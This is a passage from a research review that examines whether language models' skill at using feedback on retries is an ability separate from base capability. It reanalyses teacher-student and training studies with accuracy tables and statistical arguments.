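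Enevoldsen and colleagues used a model of this kind to study how well mathematical skill carries over between 15 languages. One factor was whether a language model reasoned at length before answering. Reasoning raised the log-odds of success, but by less in larger language models. They also refitted the statistical model at several performance thresholds to check that scores close to the ceiling had not caused their results. The same approach would work for feedback.

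Analyzing individual problems also avoids a distortion in log-odds calculated from total scores. Suppose a model solves half the problems 10% of the time and the other half 90%, for an average of 50%. If feedback raises the log-odds by 0.85 on every problem, the two rates become 21% and 95%, and the average 58%. The change in log-odds calculated from the averages is only 0.32. A test with problems of widely varying difficulty can therefore make feedback look much less effective than one whose problems are equally hard.

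The statistical model still assumes that log-odds are the right scale, and γ could be positive even if larger models gain fewer accuracy points. The ranking is independent of the scale only when two models start from the same accuracy. The one that then scores higher with feedback has the larger raw gain, normalized gain and change in log-odds.

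## Do equally able models differ in how well they use feedback?

The cleanest way to test whether using feedback is a separate ability is to compare models that start from the same accuracy. If it is separate, some of these models should gain more than others from the same feedback, even after subtracting what each would gain from retries alone. Training should also be able to improve either feedback use or base capability without improving the other. Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation, and it is one of their main reasons for treating short-term and long-term memory as separate systems.

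### Thirteen students and thirteen teachers

The thirteen-model study by Cupiał and colleagues comes closest to the first half of this test. The models came from the open-weight Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS families. Pairing every student with every teacher gave 169 pairs per task. The tasks were 512 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, 512 programming problems from Codeforces, 300 linguistic puzzles from Linguini and 400 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI.

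On every retry, the student received its latest failed attempt and the teacher's comment on it. The teacher had to point out the most important mistake without giving the answer, which it did not have either. On the programming problems and grid puzzles, the teacher also received a report on how the attempt had failed.

In the retry control, the student saw its last attempt and a request to revise it, but no comments. Like the placebo in the code-repair experiments, this control includes any harm from seeing a failed draft. In a third condition, each model commented on its own attempts. The table gives average accuracy after ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets. "Best teacher" means the teacher that each student did best with.

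| Condition | Omni-MATH | Codeforces | Linguini | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry control | 43.9% (+20.7) | 52.8% (+17.8) | 12.0% (+7.6) | 18.2% (+11.6) |
| Own comments | 48.6% (+24.7) | 57.0% (+23.8) | 12.6% (+9.1) | 26.9% (+17.1) |
| Best teacher | 60.5% (+36.9) | 68.7% (+35.1) | 21.6% (+17.6) | 33.2% (+23.1) |

Retries without comments produced 43% to 56% of the gain that students made with their best teacher. A model's comments on its own work added 0.6 to 8.7 points to final accuracy, while the best teacher added 9.6 to 16.6.

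One of these figures is too high. On the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, Gemma4-31B solved 10.5% on its first attempt in the retry control but 53% in the other two conditions. The first attempt comes before any feedback, so the three scores should agree, and something else about the runs must have differed. Without this model, the benefit of a model's own comments falls from 8.7 points to about 5, and the benefit of the best teacher's comments falls from 15 to about 12.

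### The case for two capabilities

Cupiał and colleagues conclude that first-attempt accuracy and the use of feedback are different capabilities, because students with similar first-attempt accuracy had very different normalized gains. Their main example compares GPT-OSS-120B with Gemma4-31B. Averaged over all teachers, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 68.3% to 81.2% on Codeforces, while Gemma4-31B rose from 57.5% to 91.1%. On Linguini, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 13.7% to 25.4% and Gemma4-31B from 9.5% to 36.8%.

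The normalized gains and this example both include what the students would have achieved by retrying without feedback. We can subtract that using the study's results for individual students. The last column below is the feedback-specific share u, the fraction of problems unsolved after plain retries that the student solves with feedback.

| Task and student | First attempt | Ten attempts, no feedback | Ten attempts, best teacher | u |
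|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, GPT-OSS-120B | 53.5% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 6% |
| Omni-MATH, Gemma4-31B | 42.4% | 66.0% | 72.9% | 20% |
| Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B | 68.1% | 77.5% | 86.5% | 40% |
| Codeforces, Gemma4-31B | 57.1% | 84.2% | 93.0% | 56% |
| Linguini, GPT-OSS-120B | 15.4% | 27.7% | 36.7% | 12% |
| Linguini, Gemma4-31B | 12.8% | 32.1% | 43.7% | 17% |

On Codeforces, Gemma4-31B gained 35.2 points and GPT-OSS-120B gained 17.8, each with its best teacher. But compared with retrying without feedback, feedback added 8.8 points for Gemma and 9.0 for GPT-OSS, so the difference came from retries. Gemma's first-attempt accuracy evidently understated what it could do alone.

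Gemma still has the higher u on all three tasks. It also did better with an average teacher, finishing 6.9 points above its retry score on Codeforces, compared with 3.7 for GPT-OSS. The two models therefore probably do differ in how well they use feedback, though by much less than the raw gains suggest. On Omni-MATH, the 14-point gap in u has a standard error of about 12, so it could easily be due to chance.

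The second argument is that the student's identity accounts for 80% to 96% of the variation in gain among the 169 pairs, depending on the task, and the teacher's identity for 1% to 13%. In a workshop abstract, Cupiał and colleagues infer that improvement is limited mainly by the student's ability to turn a diagnosis into a correct next attempt.

But students also differ in base capability, headroom and luck with retries. On Omni-MATH, the thirteen students' gains without feedback correlate at 0.75 with their gains with their best teacher. Much of the variation attributed to the student would therefore exist even without feedback. The students also differed greatly in size, and a narrower range would have lowered their share of the variation.

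Teachers mattered more than these percentages suggest. For a given student, final accuracy was on average 9 to 16 points higher with the best teacher than with the worst, depending on the task. In a further test with Gemma models on Linguini, final accuracy rose from 19.5% to 46.3% when the teacher knew the answer. Some of that gain may come from teachers leaking the answer, although an audit found leaks in no more than 5% of their messages. The teacher's lack of knowledge was a major limit on this task. In mathematics and programming, whether the teacher knew the answer or solution made much less difference.

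### What retries leave over

The table below applies the same calculation to all thirteen students on Omni-MATH, in order of their scores without feedback.

| Student | First attempt | Ten attempts, no feedback | Ten attempts, best teacher | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.7% | 11.1% | 28.3% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 5.9% | 22.3% | 41.6% | 25% |
| Llama 3B | 11.6% | 22.9% | 46.7% | 31% |
| Llama 8B | 9.4% | 24.6% | 51.8% | 36% |
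| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.8% | 34.4% | 68.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11.1% | 40.0% | 65.4% | 42% |
| Gemma4 E2B | 26.1% | 48.4% | 65.8% | 34% |
| Gemma4 26B | 23.4% | 49.8% | 68.0% | 36% |
| Gemma4 E4B | 45.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 12.1% | 61.7% | 72.5% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.5% | 65.1% | 70.1% | 14% |
| Gemma4 31B | 42.4% | 66.0% | 72.9% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 53.5% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 6% |

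Llama 8B's figure in the last column is six times GPT-OSS-120B's, and Llama 1B's is about the same as Gemma4-31B's. These figures don't rank the models by skill at using feedback, mainly because the strong students had no teacher much stronger than themselves. Gemma4-26B was the best teacher for ten of the thirteen students. Llama 8B could learn a great deal from it, but GPT-OSS-120B already solved more of the problems on its own than Gemma4-26B did.

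The final scores also suggest this. The nine students with the best retry scores started between 10% and 54%, but all finished between 65% and 73%. The teachers may have been unable to explain the remaining problems, or the answer key may be wrong for some of them. If the highest attainable score were 75%, u would be 77% for Gemma4-31B, 54% for Llama 8B and 26% for GPT-OSS-120B, which would change their ranking.

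Choosing the teacher after seeing the results also inflates u. The best of thirteen equally good teachers can score a few points above the average by luck alone. GPT-OSS-120B finished only 1.9 points above its retry score, so it may have gained nothing from feedback on this task.

The first-attempt scores are also a questionable measure of base capability. Qwen3.5 27B solved only 12% of the problems on its first attempt, about the same as the 4B and 9B versions, but reached 62% by retrying without feedback. Llama 3B also started at about 12% but reached only 23%. Gemma4-26B started at 23%, far below the smaller Gemma4-E4B's 45%.

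A limit on output length could explain this. On Omni-MATH, a model could write at most 8,192 tokens per attempt, and models that reason at length can use that many before they state an answer. The checker would then mark the attempt wrong however good the reasoning was. Such failures depend partly on how long the model happens to write, so retrying fixes many of them. If each attempt had a 12% chance of success, ten independent attempts at equally hard problems would solve 72% of them, and Qwen3.5 27B came much closer to that than Llama 3B did.

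If so, the five models that started between 9% and 12% were not equally able. Matching students on first-attempt accuracy would pair Llama 3B with Qwen3.5 27B. Their normalized gains with the best teacher were 40% and 68%, but without any feedback they were already 13% and 56%.

### Students matched on both scores

It is safer to match students on the retry score as well. Llama 3B and Llama 8B are close on both measures in two tasks.

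| Task | Student | First attempt | Ten attempts, no feedback | Ten attempts, best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | Llama 3B | 11.6% | 22.9% | 46.7% |
| Omni-MATH | Llama 8B | 9.4% | 24.6% | 51.8% |
| Codeforces | Llama 3B | 5.2% | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Codeforces | Llama 8B | 6.5% | 14.5% | 45.9% |

With feedback, the larger model finished 5 points ahead in mathematics and 9 points ahead in programming. The 9-point gap is about three times its standard error, but the 5-point gap could be chance. Both models had the same best teacher on Omni-MATH but different ones on Codeforces. Qwen3.5 2B had almost the same retry score as Llama 8B on Omni-MATH and the same best teacher, but finished 10 points lower.

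Other matched students differ less. Gemma4-E2B and Gemma4-26B had retry scores of 48% and 50% on Omni-MATH and finished at 66% and 68%. The three strongest students had retry scores of 65% to 68% and finished within about 3 points of one another. However, the apparent ceiling near 73% could hide differences among these models.

The Llama pair is the study's best evidence that equally able students can differ in how much they gain from feedback. But the retry score counts only the problems that a student can solve unaided. Two students may both be unable to find the central idea of a proof, while only one can complete the proof if given the idea. That difference in mathematical ability would show up only with feedback. Ruling it out would require giving both students the same idea as part of a fresh problem.

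### Training one ability without the other

A training experiment avoids many of these difficulties because it compares versions of the same model. Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems through dialogues of up to four turns with a teacher that knew the answer. They trained another copy on single answers, with four times as many answers per problem so that both copies generated a similar amount of text. The two had comparable first-attempt accuracy on 500 new problems, but the dialogue-trained copy's lead grew over conversations of up to ten turns.

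When the benefit of dialogue training carried over to programming, it appeared only in revisions. Both copies' first programming attempts were about as good as the original model's.

Another test presents a mathematics problem either in full or in pieces, one piece per turn. Training on single answers raised accuracy on full problems from 92.0% to 94.4%, and training on dialogues raised it to 94.1%. When the problem came in pieces, single-answer training raised accuracy only from 62.7% to 63.7%, while dialogue training raised it to 69.9%. The two methods improved base capability about equally, but only dialogue training helped much with information that arrived later. This skill is related to using feedback but differs from it, because the later turns supply missing parts of the problem rather than comments on an answer.

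Cook and colleagues also used a graded measure, the model's loss on the correct answer after each of the teacher's comments. This loss showed no clear trend over the conversation for the original model but fell steadily for a version trained on successful dialogues. All-or-nothing scoring therefore cannot explain this improvement.

The widening lead after equal first attempts matches what Klissarov and colleagues found in the same model. Training the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash on single answers improved its use of feedback on HardMath2 only slightly, far less than training it on dialogues did. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, since when they checked the tests on untrained models, the teacher gave away the solution in only 0.3% of cases.

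They trained a model both to predict the teacher's comments and to respond to them, then let it criticize and correct its own answers. The model did better this way than with a teacher that knew the solution. Part of what it learned must therefore be useful without outside feedback, which makes the skill of using feedback harder to define.

Neither team included a retry control, so the trained models may just have become better at retrying. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that this can happen. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and after each wrong answer it saw only a message to try again. Its success over several attempts rose by up to 14% compared with ordinary single-answer training, and its first attempts did not get worse. This improvement cannot have come from learning to use a diagnosis,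 because the message contained none.

The same researchers found that single-answer training has the opposite effect on later attempts, producing models they call "effective solvers but poor revisers". They took models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and measured the share of distinct answers each gave when asked repeatedly. That share fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a model with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion. After the researchers' own single-answer training, a model that failed a problem five times gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases.

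Their explanation is that training concentrates probability on fewer answers. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), two independent attempts agree with probability

Σ q(y)²

A model that chooses evenly among five answers repeats its first answer on a second try 20% of the time, while one that gives a single answer with probability 0.9 does so at least 81% of the time. First attempts can therefore improve while revisions get worse, even if the model's understanding of feedback has not changed. In that case, first-attempt ability does separate from a second ability, but the second is the ability to vary answers rather than to use feedback.

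In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) object that earlier work tested dialogue-trained models on successive attempts and single-answer models on independent ones. Successive attempts have an advantage, because the model is told which answers failed. They tested both kinds of model in both ways on GSM8K, telling the models only that an answer was wrong or badly formatted. The two did about equally well over eight successive attempts, but the dialogue-trained model did worse on independent ones. A reward that favored early success reduced this gap.

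This result counts against the idea that any kind of practice in dialogue builds skill at using feedback. It is less relevant to written critiques, which give the model something to act on. The test of independent attempts is odd, because the researchers report that they switched off random sampling. The eight attempts should then be nearly identical, so the measure would be close to first-attempt accuracy.

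### First and second attempts after training

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each of the two attempts allowed. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and used a much larger Qwen3 model to write the critiques. The two MATH-500 rows differ in the problems used for training.

| Task | Untrained, first → second attempt | Trained on single answers, first attempt | Trained on dialogues, first → second attempt |
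|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% → 11.9% | 37.3% | 35.2% → 63.6% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% → 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% → 83.6% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% → 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% → 97.8% |
| MATH-500, first training set | 37.6% → 58.3% | 52.6% | 52.3% → 69.2% |
| MATH-500, second training set | 37.6% → 58.3% | 55.8% | 57.8% → 74.1% |

On the logic and path puzzles, the two kinds of training produced almost the same first-attempt accuracy, but dialogue training also raised the share of errors the model corrected, from 6% to 44% on the logic puzzles and from 0% to 73% on the path puzzles. In mathematics, practice with critiques mostly improved first attempts. The untrained model already corrected 33% of its mathematics errors, and dialogue training raised this only to 35% or 39%.

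The study's table of second attempts omits the model trained on single answers, which might have corrected just as many errors. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a message stating only whether the answer was correct, second attempts were less accurate, which suggests that the content of the critiques mattered. But the critiques may have helped by revealing answers. In one example, the model adds two numbers wrongly at the end of a solution, and the critique states the correct sum, which is also the answer to the problem.

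*TurnWise* (2026) reports a similar separation in general conversation. Adding synthetic conversations to training on human preferences improved performance over several turns and left most single-turn scores unchanged. Adding them to training on example replies lowered some single-turn scores.

### An early sign from 2023

The idea that training can improve a model's answers but harm its ability to revise them is older than these studies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced MINT, a set of 586 problems in reasoning, programming and household tasks, and tested 20 models on it. A model had up to five turns, could run programs, and could propose two solutions. In one condition, it was told only that its first solution was wrong. In the other, GPT-4 also commented on its work. Both conditions allow the same number of turns, so the difference in performance is a fair measure of the gain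 from GPT-4's feedback.

Each cell of the table gives a model's figure before and after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Instruction tuning trains a model on example responses to requests, and RLHF trains it toward replies that people prefer.

| Model and training | Success in one turn | Success in five turns, no comments | Added by GPT-4's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
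| LLaMA-2 7B, RLHF | 0.2% → 1.0% | 9.7% → 7.3% | 4.9 → 1.7 points |
| LLaMA-2 13B, RLHF | 0.2% → 4.1% | 14.5% → 11.9% | 8.7 → 5.6 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, RLHF | 1.9% → 4.3% | 26.4% → 17.9% | 8.9 → 8.7 |
| CodeLLaMA 7B, instruction tuning | 0.3% → 0.3% | 4.3% → 8.7% | 11.9 → 17.2 |
| CodeLLaMA 13B, instruction tuning | 0.5% → 1.5% | 18.4% → 14.5% | 13.5 → 7.8 |
| CodeLLaMA 34B, instruction tuning | 0.2% → 2.6% | 28.2% → 17.1% | 14.5 → 10.2 |
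| Lemur 70B, instruction tuning | 1.0% → 3.8% | 26.3% → 37.0% | 7.5 → 6.7 |

In six of the seven cases, the training raised success in one turn and lowered the gain from comments. The scores for one turn are too close to zero to measure base capability well, so this is weak evidence that the ability to use feedback can fall while base capability rises. In five cases the training also lowered success over five turns without comments, so the harm was not specific to feedback. Some of the harm came from formatting. On every programming task, the tuned CodeLLaMA 34B marked its code with a label from its training data instead of the one specified in the instructions.

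Two Anthropic models show why the control matters. Claude Instant 1 scored 12.1% with one turn and 45.9% with five, while Claude 2 rose from 26.4% to 39.9%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the older line of models benefited more from interaction. But this interaction consisted of running programs and learning that an answer was wrong. GPT-4's comments helped Claude 2 more, adding 10.1 points compared with 6.5 for Claude Instant.

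### Regression on general capability

Exact matches between models are rare, and a regression can make use of models that do not match. One first gives each model a general capability score C, based on benchmarks that involve no feedback, and then fits

u = α + βC + residual

where α and β are constants. A model with a positive residual gains more from feedback than its general capability predicts. A single large residual could be noise. If using feedback is a separate ability, the same models should have positive residuals on different tasks and in repeated runs.

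*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides a suitable capability score, a single number per model that predicts most benchmark scores well. But an analysis of nearly the same data found a second component, which is high in models that are strong at programming and weak at vision and mathematics. Such a model could have a positive residual on a code repair test just because it is good at code. Adding each model's retry score on the same task to the regression would help correct for this.

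*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor behind all the ordinary benchmarks it examined, plus some correlations that this factor did not explain. For example, models that did better on one knowledge test than the general factor predicted tended to do so on another. A similar leftover correlation among feedback tests would be evidence that using feedback is a separate ability.

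*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a formal version called the bifactor model. In simplified notation, a model's score on a test item is

score = λ₁g + λ₂s + error

where g is general ability, s is an ability needed only for one group of tests, and the λ values show how strongly the item depends on each. With feedback tests as the group, s would be the ability to use feedback. The method assumes that g and s are uncorrelated. If abler models also tend to be better at using feedback, it will credit the overlap to g and understate the separate ability.

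According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), existing methods do not separate model size from capability well enough. A capability score that partly reflects size would absorb some of the effect of size on the use of feedback, which is the effect a scaling analysis is meant to measure.

No one seems to have published such a regression for feedback, but the results from Cupiał and colleagues allow a rough one. Here C is each student's Omni-MATH score after ten attempts without feedback, and u is measured on Codeforces and Linguini. C predicts u well on both tasks, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.67. The residuals from the two tasks correlate at 0.71. Llama 8B did about 7 points better than predicted on both tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse than predicted on both.

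The correlation of 0.71 is consistent with a separate ability, but there are other explanations. One mathematics score is a crude measure of general capability, and a better measure might explain some of the shared residual. Models that often ran out of tokens could also appear to use feedback well on every task if a teacher's comment helped them finish sooner. The values of u on Omni-MATH are almost uncorrelated with those on the other two tasks, although the ceiling on that test may be the reason. Thirteen models from four families are too few to decide among these explanations.
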